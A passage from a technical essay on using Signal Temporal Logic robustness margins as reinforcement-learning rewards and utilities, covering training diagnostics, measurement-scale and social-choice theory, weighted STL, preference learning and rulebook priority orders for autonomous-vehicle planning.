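| Reach a corner within 7 steps (Aksaray and colleagues) | 99.9% | 0.52 | 100% | 1.50 |
| Keep visiting two cells, each within every 2 steps (Aksaray and colleagues) | 73.2% | 0.08 | 93.6% | 0.42 |
| Reach a region, then stay out of it for a while (Jones and colleagues) | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.26 |
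| Keep visiting two kinds of region, each within every 4 steps (Jones and colleagues) | 0% | −0.64 | 100% | 0.11 |

The difference was large for the tasks with repeated visits, which random actions rarely complete. An agent trained on the probability of satisfying the requirement gets no guidance until it happens to succeed, whereas one trained on the margin gets partial credit for near misses. If no policy can satisfy the requirement, they all have a probability of zero, but those that come closest still have a higher margin.

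These results are about how quickly an agent learns. Jones and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training, an agent that maximises the probability of satisfaction will reach a probability at least as high as one that maximises the margin. They also try to prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest expected margin has the highest probability of satisfaction. But their argument holds the typical margins of successful and failed runs fixed while the probability of success rises. Real policies can differ in both their margins and their probability of success, as the policies with margins of +0.1 and +5 do.

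Bartocci and colleagues measured the correlation between the average margin and the probability of satisfaction in their chemical network. When they varied the threshold in the requirement, the correlation was 0.84 and the relationship followed an S-shaped curve. When they varied a reaction rate, the correlation was 0.97 and the relationship was almost linear. They add that a system can still have a large average margin and a small probability of satisfaction. A high correlation as one setting varies doesn't mean that the two objectives will rank two quite different policies in the same order.

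Bartocci and colleagues also combine the two objectives by maximising the average margin and subtracting a penalty if the probability of satisfaction falls below a chosen level. For the chemical network, they set this level at 75% and searched for the best reaction rate. In ten searches they found rates at which every simulated run satisfied the requirement, with an average margin of 349 molecules. The penalty therefore didn't apply at these rates, so the example doesn't show how well it resolves a conflict between the two objectives.

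An engineer can also cap the margin so that very successful runs cannot make up for failures. In the example with two policies, the cap would have to be below 0.22 for the reliable policy to score higher. The right cap depends on how often and how badly the other policy fails, which is usually unknown before training. A simpler precaution is to train on the margin, which gives partial credit, and then choose the resulting policy with the highest satisfaction rate.

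### Signs of failed training

Masking can stop an agent from learning part of a task. If a vehicle drives 30 km/h too fast, its final margin is −30 whether it passes obstacles at 1 m or 3 m. The reward therefore doesn't reinforce an improvement in distance, and the agent may lose that improvement in later training. An "and" operator with shadow-lifting gives some credit for such progress, but the difference in scale between speed and distance can make this credit very small.

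Summed rewards have the opposite problem, since an agent can collect surplus margin on the easy parts of a task. A vehicle rewarded for its distance and speed margins at every step can score very well by parking far from any obstacle and never reaching its destination. Rewards that are always negative can be just as misleading. Under the "always" reward of Aksaray and colleagues with β = 1, a vehicle with a constant margin of 1 loses 0.37 per step, or 37 over 100 steps. If a violation ended the episode, the vehicle could reduce its total loss to 2.7 by violating the requirement by 1 at the first step.

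The average margin can also rise while the satisfaction rate stays flat. Bartocci and colleagues split the average into two parts:

average margin = P · (average margin of passing runs) + (1 − P) · (average margin of failing runs),

where P is the probability of satisfaction and no run has a margin of exactly zero. Here are three possible states of an agent during training:

| | Satisfaction rate | Average of passing runs | Average of failing runs | Overall average |
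|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Later, failures less severe | 60% | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Later, successes larger | 60% | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |

In the second row, the agent's failing runs are getting closer to meeting the requirement, and further training may raise the satisfaction rate. In the third row, only runs that already pass are improving. The overall average is the same in both. Some ways of reporting results hide this difference. Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, count negative margins as zero in their averages to keep a few very bad runs from dominating, so narrow and severe failures count the same.

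A useful training log therefore contains several quantities besides the return:

- the satisfaction rate over complete test episodes, computed with the exact formula
- the average margins of passing and failing runs, and the margin of the worst run
- the margin of each part of the requirement in its own units, and how often each part determines the overall margin
- the length of each episode and the reason it ended
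- each component of the reward, if the reward has several.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained an agent on a simulated motorway to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. They used formulas covering at most 10 steps to set the reward and separate formulas covering 100 steps to judge the result. After every 100,000 training steps, they ran 100 test episodes and logged the value of every formula. The log showed how changing one penalty affected the agent's choice of lane, which they could not have seen from the total reward alone.

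The number of test episodes limits how precisely the satisfaction rate can be estimated. If all 100 episodes satisfy the requirement, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% at the same level takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

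## Whether a margin can serve as a utility

A planner that trades effort against the margin, or an agent that maximises its expected return, acts as if a higher margin always meant a better run and equal differences in margin were equally valuable, so that a metre gained in one run makes up for a metre lost in another. This treats the margin as what economists call a utility, a number that represents somebody's preferences by being higher for the outcomes that person prefers. An ordinal utility only ranks the outcomes, while a cardinal utility also has meaningful ratios of differences between its values. If three runs have cardinal utilities of 1, 2 and 4, the step from the second to the third is worth twice the step from the first to the second.

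The distance from a signal to a threshold is a fact about the signal, and it may or may not match anyone's preferences.

### The scale a margin is on

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any increasing function does this. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, only changes of the form ax + b with a > 0 do. On a ratio scale, such as length, only multiplication by a positive constant does. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives a test in which numbers that still serve their purpose after being squared or cubed are not even on an interval scale.

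Verdicts alone do not show that a margin can serve as a utility. If d is a distance, the verdict on "d − 2 ≥ 0" determines only the sign of the margin. Even if greater distances must also get higher scores, an engineer can replace d − 2 with (d − 2)³, or with any other increasing function of it that maps zero to zero. This preserves every verdict and the order of the runs but changes the differences between margins, so 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 8 and 27. A policy that always achieves a margin of 2 has the same average as one that achieves 1 and 3 equally often, but after cubing, their averages are 8 and 14.

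Measuring the margin as a physical distance removes most of this freedom. The requirement sets the zero and leaves only the unit to choose, so the margin is on a ratio scale even when the underlying quantity is on an interval scale. A battery at 50 °C with a limit of 60 °C has a margin of 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 122 and 140 degrees, and the margin is 18. The constant of 32 degrees cancels because a margin is a difference between two readings. Stevens likewise notes that periods between calendar dates are on a ratio scale, although the dates themselves are on an interval scale.

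The ratio scale here measures distance, though, not value. Narens (1981) observes that anyone who assumes a type of scale for a variable implicitly makes empirical assumptions about it. Anyone who uses metres as units of value assumes that somebody cares as much about the thirtieth metre of clearance as about the third.

The type of scale also limits which summaries of a set of test runs make sense. The satisfaction rate uses only the signs of the margins, and the median run depends only on their order. An average requires equal intervals, which combined margins often lack. If distance sets the margin in half the runs and speed sets it in the other half, the average adds metres to km/h even though each run has a single score.

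### Preferences between gambles

The standard test for a cardinal utility is a choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles obey a few axioms of consistency, there is a number for each outcome whose expected value represents those choices. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes the two properties that make such a function useful: it is higher for preferred outcomes, and the option with the highest expected value is the preferred one. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding a constant changes no choice, so a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is on an interval scale. (Some engineering papers use the word more loosely. Halder and colleagues, for example, call any function that reproduces an order a utility function.)

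An analyst can measure such a utility by asking a person to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. For the distance requirement, the analyst assigns utility 0 to contact with the obstacle (a margin of −2 m) and utility 1 to a margin of 10 m. The person then chooses between a run that passes at exactly 2 m (a margin of 0) and a gamble that gives the 10 m margin with probability p and a collision otherwise. The utility of a margin of 0 is the value of p at which the person finds both equally good.

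If the margin were the utility, p would be 1/6, because 0 lies one sixth of the way from −2 to 10. The person would then be willing to swap a pass at exactly the required distance for a gamble with a five-in-six chance of a collision. Few people would accept even a 1% chance, so the utility of the threshold is above 0.99 for most people. The margin therefore ranks outcomes correctly but is a poor guide to which risks to accept. This is also why an agent that maximises its expected margin can learn to violate a requirement more often than necessary.

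### What the minimum, sum and product presuppose

Several requirements raise a further problem, because their margins have to be compared with each other. Take a third run of the vehicle, R, with margins of 2 m and 3 km/h:

| Run | Distance margin | Speed margin | Sum, speed in km/h | Sum, speed in m/s | Product, speed in km/h | Product, speed in m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 m | 2 km/h | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
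| Q | 0.7 m | 6 km/h | 6.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| R | 2 m | 3 km/h | 5.0 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

R has larger margins than P on both requirements, so all these rules rank it above P. Q and R are harder to compare, because R has 1.3 m more clearance and Q is 3 km/h further below the speed limit. The sum ranks Q higher when speed is measured in km/h and R higher when it is measured in m/s, just as a change of units reversed the ranking of P and Q under the minimum. The product ranks R higher in both units.

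Social choice theory explains these differences. It studies how to combine the preferences or welfare of many people into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this from people's separate rankings alone while meeting a few modest conditions. Amartya Sen then allowed rules to use utility numbers and asked which comparisons between people those numbers would have to support. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) reviews the results. The same mathematics applies to margins if requirements replace people and runs replace social states.

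The sum needs comparable gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's utilities in those two.
- An alternative that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- Swapping the names of the people changes nothing.
- The ranking stays the same if each person's utilities go up by a constant of their own, or if all utilities are multiplied by the same positive number.

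The last condition means that comparisons between sums do not depend on where the thresholds lie. If the required distance were 1 m instead of 2 m, every distance margin would rise by 1, and Q's sum would still exceed R's by 1.7 with speed in km/h. But adding the margins requires deciding how many km/h a metre is worth. Q ranks above R only if that figure is less than about 2.3, and the order reverses if it is more.

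The sum also lets a surplus on one requirement make up for a shortfall on another. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes this for teams of robots, where a guarantee on the combined payoff lets one robot's gains offset another's losses. For the vehicle, a run that comes 0.5 m too close to the obstacle but stays 20 km/h below the limit has a sum of 19.5, which is higher than the sum for any of the three runs in the table.

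The condition about names is natural for people but not for requirements, since nobody thinks a collision and a speeding offence should count equally. Roberts notes that without this condition, the admissible rules are weighted sums. An engineer may therefore give requirements different weights, but the theorem does not determine what those weights should be.

Taking the minimum requires comparable levels, meaning that one can judge whether 0.8 m to spare is worse than 2 km/h to spare. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the same increasing function is applied to every margin. Assuming comparable levels instead of comparable gains, and two further mild conditions, d'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin, a refinement of the minimum that breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. Leximin meets the second of these conditions, which the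 plain minimum violates because of masking.

If utilities can't be compared between people, one person's preferences must decide every ranking in which that person is not indifferent. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's framework, giving the utilities a common zero allows no additional rules if that zero can move and each person's utility keeps its own unit.

Margins are in a slightly better position, because each requirement fixes its own zero for good. Only the units are arbitrary, and Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, work out which rules survive when each person's unit can change separately. For positive values, every continuous rule that ranks an alternative higher when it is better for everyone must be a product of powers,

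a^p · b^q,

with exponents p and q that are not negative. The plain product, with p = q = 1, is therefore a natural choice for passing runs. It treats equal percentage changes as equal: doubling the distance margin makes up for halving the speed margin.

Although the product ranks the vehicles the same way in any units, the ranking still depends on the exponents, which act as weights, and on the thresholds. R's distance margin is about 2.9 times Q's, while its speed margin is half of Q's. With equal exponents R ranks higher, but if the exponent for speed is more than about 1.5 times the one for distance, Q does. If the required distance were 1 m, the products with speed in km/h would be 10.2 for Q and 9 for R, so Q would rank higher even though both vehicles had moved in the same way as before.

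Failing runs are a more serious problem. A run that is 1 m too close and 10 km/h too fast has margins of −1 and −10, so its product is +10, higher than R's. A cleverer formula cannot fix this, because Weymark and Tsui prove that once negative values are allowed, the only continuous rules whose rankings stay the same when each person's unit is changed separately are those that let a single person decide. For margins, that means ranking all runs by one requirement.

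| Rule | Changes that leave the ranking intact | What somebody must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | one increasing function applied to all margins | whether 0.8 m to spare is worse than 2 km/h to spare |
| Sum | a separate constant added to each margin; one factor for all | how many km/h one more metre is worth |
| Product of positive margins | a separate positive factor for each margin | whether 10% more distance margin is worth 10% more speed margin |

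These theorems apply to rules that use only the numbers. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that this is too restrictive. They follow Sen, who pointed out that if everyone's measured welfare doubles, people may be twice as well off or the unit may have been halved. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish the two, so if it ignores changes of unit, it must also ignore the real improvement. Morreau and Weymark avoid this by making the scale part of the input.

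Engineers can do the same by storing each margin with its unit. A team might use a weighted sum for most runs but give distance absolute priority whenever its margin is below 0.5 m. Converting the margins to centimetres changes nothing if the team also converts the 0.5 m and the weights. Scores other than products can therefore also be safe from accidental changes of unit. Whichever score it uses, the team has to decide what its units are worth, although a product makes this seem unnecessary.

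### Whether spare margin has value

The product's ranking also assumes that every further km/h below the limit is worth having. Suppose the team decides that more than 2 km/h to spare brings no benefit and caps the speed margin there. P's margin stays at 2 km/h, but Q's drops from 6 to 2. Q's product therefore falls from 4.2 to 1.4 while P's stays at 1.6, so P now ranks above Q. Converting the margins to m/s doesn't change the product's ranking, with or without the cap. A cap can change it because it reflects a different judgement about how much extra margin is worth.

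Halder and colleagues go further and cap every margin at zero. The cost of a requirement in their planner is

−min(0, margin),

so a run that is 0.5 m too close costs 0.5 and a run that meets the requirement costs nothing, however large its margin. A surplus on one requirement can then never pay for a shortfall on another. The cap also ends the pressure to optimise once every requirement holds, as Dalrymple and colleagues demand. For some requirements a large surplus is even harmful. A car travelling at 5 km/h has a margin of 45 km/h on the speed limit, and it is a nuisance to everyone behind it.

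The drawback is that P, Q and R all receive a penalty of zero, as would a run that passed exactly 2 m from the obstacle. If the planner's model is slightly wrong, that last run may well violate the requirement. The margin indicates how large a disturbance can be without changing the verdict, so spare margin protects against such errors.

The two views fit together once planned margins are kept apart from actual ones. Suppose nobody values clearance beyond 2 m for its own sake, so only actual shortfalls matter. Suppose also that the vehicle's actual distance differs from the planned distance by an unknown amount that stays the same throughout a run, and that this error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m:

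| Planned distance margin | Chance of a violation | Average shortfall (counting passes as zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 20 cm |
| 0.7 m | 8.1% | 1.8 cm |
| 0.8 m | 5.5% | 1.2 cm |
| 2 m | 0.003% | less than 0.001 cm |

A planner that minimised only the average shortfall would still leave room to spare, but the value of extra room falls quickly. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 m cuts the chance of a violation by 2.6 percentage points, while a third metre could cut it by at most 0.003 points. A better score for plans therefore rises steeply around the threshold and levels off at a distance set by the size of the likely errors, rather than growing by the same amount with every metre or staying flat from zero upwards.

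### The strongest case for margins as utilities

Calculations of this kind provide the best argument for using margins as utilities, because they turn margins on different requirements into the same kind of number. Suppose the speed also has a constant, normally distributed error, independent of the error in distance. The probability that a run meets both requirements is then

Φ(a/σ₁) · Φ(b/σ₂),

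where a and b are the two margins, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the errors, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For someone who cares only whether the requirements hold, and not by how much, this probability is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility.

| Typical errors (σ₁ and σ₂) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m and 2 km/h | 79.5% | 91.8% | 93.3% |
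| 0.1 m and 1 km/h | 97.7% | over 99.99% | 99.87% |

The order of Q and R again depends on two numbers, but both are properties of the vehicle that a team can measure. Changing units has no effect, because each margin and its typical error change together. The formula also works for negative margins, where the plain product fails. Weymark and Tsui's theorem does not apply to it, because it uses information about errors as well as the margins.

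Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, make a similar proposal for people. Human perception has limited, measurable accuracy, and they argue that the smallest difference a person can notice gives meaning to comparisons of utility differences. Dividing a margin by the typical error does much the same for requirements. Both methods add information that the original numbers don't contain.

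No conversion is necessary if, for example, a vehicle has to keep 2 m from an obstacle on each side and measures both distances with the same type of sensor. The levels of the two margins are then comparable, and the minimum shows how large an error the run can tolerate. In other cases, a physical model can convert one margin into the unit of another. With a constant braking deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs 19.3 m to stop from 50 km/h and 17.8 m from 48 km/h, so P's speed margin of 2 km/h is worth 1.5 m of stopping distance. Q's margin is worth about 4.4 m and R's about 2.2 m. Even when margins share a unit, adding them makes sense only if the dangers they protect against are about equally likely and equally bad. A metre of stopping distance helps if someone steps in front of the car, while a metre of clearance from a roadside obstacle helps if the car drifts sideways.

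People can also supply the missing values directly. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to 5 miles) and remaining fuel (15 to 250 gallons). Quantities like these appear in STL predicates. Yntema and Klem built a utility function for each pilot, then compared its predictions with the pilot's choices between 40 pairs of situations. They found the results satisfactory. Keeney also built a utility function with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where ordering too little led to shortages and ordering too much meant that blood expired. He reports that the process went very smoothly, though she had no scientific training.

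### The strongest case against

In all these examples, most of the information about value comes from sources other than the margin. The probability of meeting a requirement depends on the error model, and the pilots' utilities depend on their answers. The margin is only an input, as the distance itself would be.

The probability of satisfaction also discards severity, which was one reason for introducing margins. Once the actual distance is known, a slight infringement and a near collision both have zero probability of satisfying the requirement. To distinguish them, the team needs a curve that assigns a severity to each shortfall. The margin and the typical errors don't provide this curve, because their ratio measures certainty rather than danger.

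A second objection is that the margin depends on how a requirement is written. Two formulas with the same meaning can give the same run different margins. A utility must depend only on the outcome, and nobody's preferences change when an engineer replaces one formula with the other. Agreeing on one way to write each requirement makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't show that the chosen form gives the right ones.

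The third objection is that the value of one margin often depends on another. A clearance of 0.5 m may be plenty at walking pace but not at 50 km/h. The minimum, the sum and the product each combine the same two numbers in the same way in every situation, without accounting for whether being both too close and too fast is worse than the two faults taken separately.

Keeney's survey contains a precise version of this point. Suppose someone's preferences between gambles on distance do not depend on the speed, and the reverse also holds, a condition called utility independence. Then the joint utility must have the form

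u = k₁·u₁ + k₂·u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁·u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the separate utilities of distance and speed, each scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of the best distance combined with the worst speed, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. The last term disappears only if k₁ + k₂ = 1.

A pair of coin flips can test whether a sum of margins fits a person's preferences. The first flip gives either the best distance and the best speed, or the worst of both. The second gives either the best distance with the worst speed, or the worst distance with the best speed. Both flips have the same expected sum, but someone who especially fears being close and fast at once will prefer the second. For example, suppose the two mixed outcomes have utilities k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = 0.7, on a scale from 0 for the worst of both to 1 for the best of both. The first flip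 then has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.75. No choice of units or weights lets a sum of margins represent this preference.

Finally, it may be unclear whose utility the number is meant to be. An engineer weighing two requirements can ask one client for the exchange rate, which is easier than comparing the welfare of different people. But if the distance requirement protects a pedestrian and the speed requirement gets a passenger to work on time, the exchange rate still compares their interests.

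### The extra information that makes a margin a utility

Given these objections, a team cannot use the raw margin as a utility. For a single requirement, it has to add a value curve, which replaces the assumption that all metres are worth the same. The team can find this curve with gambles like the one between a pass at 2 m and a chance of a collision. The curve should cover the whole range that the system might reach, including severe violations.

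For several requirements the team needs a common scale. Keeney shows that utility independence of each attribute is enough to give the formula above for two attributes. For three or more it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of the rest, and that trade-offs between it and each other attribute do not depend on the levels of the remaining ones. The joint utility is then either a weighted sum or

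1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁·u₁) · … · (1 + k·kₙ·uₙ),

where k is a nonzero constant, greater than −1, chosen so that u = 1 when every uᵢ is 1. Both forms need one curve and one constant per attribute, and no question involves trading off more than two attributes at once. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, set out the theory and the procedures at book length. If independence holds only approximately, Keeney suggests that the formula may still be a good approximation, or that an analyst can fit separate functions to different regions. A team could, for instance, use one function for parking and another for driving on a main road.

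The value curves describe actual outcomes, so a planner also needs the probabilities of the disturbances that might occur. It has to average the utility over those disturbances, because the utility of the planned trajectory alone does not properly value spare margin as protection against them. The result applies only to the conditions under which people answered the questions. Yntema and Klem held wind, traffic and other relevant factors at standard levels, so a planner cannot use their functions to predict how a pilot would rank the same landings in a storm.

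A team without curves, constants or probabilities can still draw some conclusions by keeping the margins separate. If more clearance and a lower speed are never worse over the relevant ranges, R is better than P because it has both. This reasoning doesn't rank Q against either P or R. Schön and Lindemann allow unranked pairs when they compare tolerances in space and time, but a planner that has to pick one trajectory needs either the trade-off between margins or another rule for choosing.

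## Settling conflicts between requirements

Halder and colleagues compare five plans for a car behind a broken-down vehicle that blocks its lane. The car has to avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, but no trajectory does all three. In one plan, the car passes the vehicle and returns to its lane. In two others, it passes but stays outside the lane, and one of these gets further along the road than any other plan. In the fourth, the car stays in its lane and makes little progress, and the fifth ends in a collision.

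The margins alone don't establish that the first plan is better, though most people would choose it. Being 1 m outside the lane and falling 30 m behind schedule are both violations, and a planner needs another rule to compare them.

### Weights inside the formula

Weighted STL attaches a positive number to each part of a formula to express how important it is. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, introduced it partly for tasks that conflict. The weights do not affect the true-or-false verdict, only the margin. In the weighted version of the min-max semantics, the rule for "and" first divides the weights by their sum. If p is a part's share of the total weight and a is its margin, the part counts as

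(1 − p) · a if it holds, and p · a if it fails,

and the score is the smallest of these numbers.

Suppose a signal must stay above 1, with weight 4, and below 3, with weight 2. The requirements' shares of the total weight are 2/3 and 1/3. If the signal meets both requirements by 0.25, the first counts as 0.083 and the second as 0.167, so the score is the lower value, 0.083. If it misses both by 0.25, they count as −0.167 and −0.083, so the score is −0.167. In both cases, the more important requirement sets the score.

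Both factors are positive, so the score is still sound, but its size no longer equals the disturbance the signal can tolerate. For example, the passing signal tolerates 0.25 but scores 0.083. The size also depends on how many parts the formula has. With ten equally weighted requirements, missing one by 1 m gives a score of −0.1.

For "or", the factors are reversed, so an alternative with more weight scores higher when it holds. Mehdipour and colleagues planned a route for a simulated robot that had to visit region A or region B, which were equally easy to reach. The robot went to A when A had twice the weight of B, and to B when they swapped the weights. Weights on individual moments work similarly and can, for example, reward an early arrival.

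Their example of a conflict is a car on a two-lane road that must either drive through a blocked section or leave its lane. Under a weighted version of their AGM margin, each path has a margin of −0.25 on the requirement it violates, so the car leaves its lane if avoiding the blocked section has slightly more weight than staying in the lane. But if the obstacle were longer and the margin for leaving the lane were −0.75, avoiding the blocked section would need more than three times the weight of staying in the lane to produce the same choice. Weights that produce sensible behaviour at one obstacle may fail at the next, and Halder and colleagues list this dependence on the scenario among their main objections to weights.

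The effect of the weights also depends on the units. Suppose the car must stay in its lane and keep moving at 20 km/h or more, and the lane requirement has five times the weight of the speed requirement. Passing takes the car 1.5 m out of its lane, and waiting brings its speed to zero. Under the weighted min-max rule, passing scores −1.25. Waiting scores −3.33 with speed in km/h, so the car passes, but −0.93 with speed in m/s, so the car waits.

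Adjusting the weights cannot fully undo a change of units under this rule. After the switch to m/s, the speed requirement's weight has to be multiplied by 3.6 to keep failing runs in the same order, but divided by 3.6 to keep passing runs in the same order, because the factor for a requirement that holds shrinks as its share of the total weight grows. The team therefore has to settle on the units, or a common scale, before discussing weights.

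Many planners add up weighted violations instead of taking the worst one. Halder and colleagues point out that such a sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans violate two requirements by (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6). The third plan's weighted sum is 6 times the total of the weights, while at least one of the other plans always has a weighted sum of at most 5 times that total, so no choice of weights makes the third plan best. A weighted minimum with equal weights does select it, because its worst violation is 6 rather than 10.

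### Learning weights from choices

Most drivers can say which of two drives they prefer, even though few could say whether staying in the lane deserves a weight of 5 or 7. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues infer the weights from such choices in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They simulated 100 trajectories of a car approaching a stop sign and 100 of a car approaching a pedestrian on a crossing, all of which obeyed the traffic rule. For each scenario, eight participants aged 25 to 35 each chose the better trajectory in 50 pairs.

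The method searches for weights that give the preferred run the higher score in as many pairs as possible. The simplest version tries 1,000 random sets of weights and keeps the best. Karagulle and colleagues fitted each participant's weights to 35 pairs, tested them on the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits. They compared the results with two standard methods that predict choices from general features of the trajectories:

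| Method | Correct on test pairs, stop sign | Correct on test pairs, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient search | 72.4% | too slow to run |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. With so few participants, the differences between methods are too small to show that weighted STL predicts choices better. Part of the error also comes from the participants, some of whom gave different answers when they saw the stop-sign pairs a second time. Every method did worse for the less consistent participants. Karagulle and colleagues add that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming.

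Weighted STL has a clear safety advantage. Positive weights never change the sign of a margin, so a run that breaks the rule can't outrank one that obeys it, whatever the participant chose. In a test with one participant's data, 100 pairs each contained one run that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. The two standard methods ranked the obeying run higher in only 40% and 31% of these pairs. Training on examples of violations raised these figures to 87% and 100%, but didn't guarantee the correct ranking for other pairs.

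But these learned weights are unsuitable for settling conflicts. Karagulle and colleagues use a simpler rule for "and", which takes the smaller of w₁·a₁ and w₂·a₂ whether the parts hold or fail. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, a 2025 paper on robotics and Formula 1, uses the same rule. Suppose a participant always prefers the run with more clearance. For clearance to set the score of passing runs, its weight must be small. But when no run can satisfy every requirement, a small weight makes a clearance violation look mild, so the planner would give up clearance first, even though this participant cares about it most. Learning weights for conflicts would require asking people to choose between runs that violate different requirements.

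### Priority orders and rulebooks

A priority order compares two plans on the most important requirement and moves on to the next only if they tie. Each step compares violations of a single requirement, so nobody has to convert units or decide how much violation of one requirement equals a given violation of another. But people do have to rank the requirements and accept that no gain on a lower one can make up for even a small loss on a higher one.

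The rulebooks that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for autonomous driving are a more flexible version of the priority order described above. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy used them. Each rule gives a run a violation score of zero or more. Two rules may share a rank or have no ranking relative to each other. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. If all the rules are in a single ranking without ties, this is the same as the priority order, which is called lexicographic.

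Censi and colleagues apply this to a stationary obstacle with four possible paths. The obstacle blocks path a. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d keep enough clearance but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle first and keeping the path short last, with clearance and lane keeping in between, unranked against each other. Paths b, c and d therefore all beat a, and c beats d, but b has no ranking against c or d. Ranking clearance above lane keeping makes c the best path, and the reverse makes b the best. In a planning experiment with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, the car crossed the lane boundary under the first ranking and passed close to the vehicle within its lane under the second.

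Rulebooks can start out incomplete and become more specific. Censi and colleagues prove that three changes never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two rules that were previously unranked relative to each other, merging rules of equal rank (for example, into a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all others. A country could therefore set the main priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

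In another experiment, changing one ranking changes which vehicle a car hits. The car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, and it can't brake in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this path gives it more distance to slow down. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle. This limits the manufacturer's liability, but the car is going faster when it hits.

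Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices, and that regulations should set priorities on safety and liability after an informed public debate. The only priority they consider settled is that human safety comes first. The company's rulebooks had about 15 rules, but the team estimates that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

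### Why a strict order is too strict

Priority orders work poorly when violations are continuous quantities. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with violations of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where the first number belongs to the more important requirement. The first plan wins by 0.001, which may be far less than a sensor can measure, and the difference between 100 and 2 is ignored. This problem doesn't arise among plans that satisfy a requirement, because their violations of it are all exactly zero and they tie. But when a requirement has to be violated, exact ties are rare, so the requirements below it hardly affect the choice.

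A strict order is also harder to optimise, because most solvers minimise a single number. A weighted sum can reproduce the order for a particular set of plans. In the example, the first cost needs a weight of more than 98,000 if the second has a weight of 1. But a gap of 0.0001 in the first cost would need a weight ten times as large, and no finite weight is enough for every gap.

More complicated formulas also fail. Halder and colleagues cite the economist Gérard Debreu for the result that a lexicographic order on continuous quantities generally has no utility function, not even an ordinal one. To see why for two costs, suppose a function u gave a lower number to every better pair. For each first cost x, u(x, 1) would be lower than u(x, 2), leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, because every pair with a smaller x must score below every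 pair with a larger one. Each gap contains a fraction, so every real number x would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed one after another.

One might instead treat violations as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance, such as 0.1, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose plans A, B and C have violations of (3.00, 3), (3.08, 2) and (3.16, 1). B beats A and C beats B, because in each pair the first violations count as equal and the second violation decides. But A beats C, because their first violations differ by 0.16.

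### Packing severity bands into one integer

Halder and colleagues sort violations into numbered severity bands, which avoids such circles because the boundaries are fixed. Two plans are equal on a requirement if their violations fall into the same band, and band 0 means no violation. The bands also make the number of possible outcomes finite, so a utility function exists.

The planner writes the band numbers next to each other in binary, with the most important requirement first. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, collisions need one binary digit, the six progress bands need three and the three lane bands need two. The score is therefore

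32 · collision band + 4 · progress band + lane band,

and lower is better. The lower-priority terms can never add up to 32, so a plan without a collision always beats one with a collision.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass and stay outside | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass, stay outside and get furthest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
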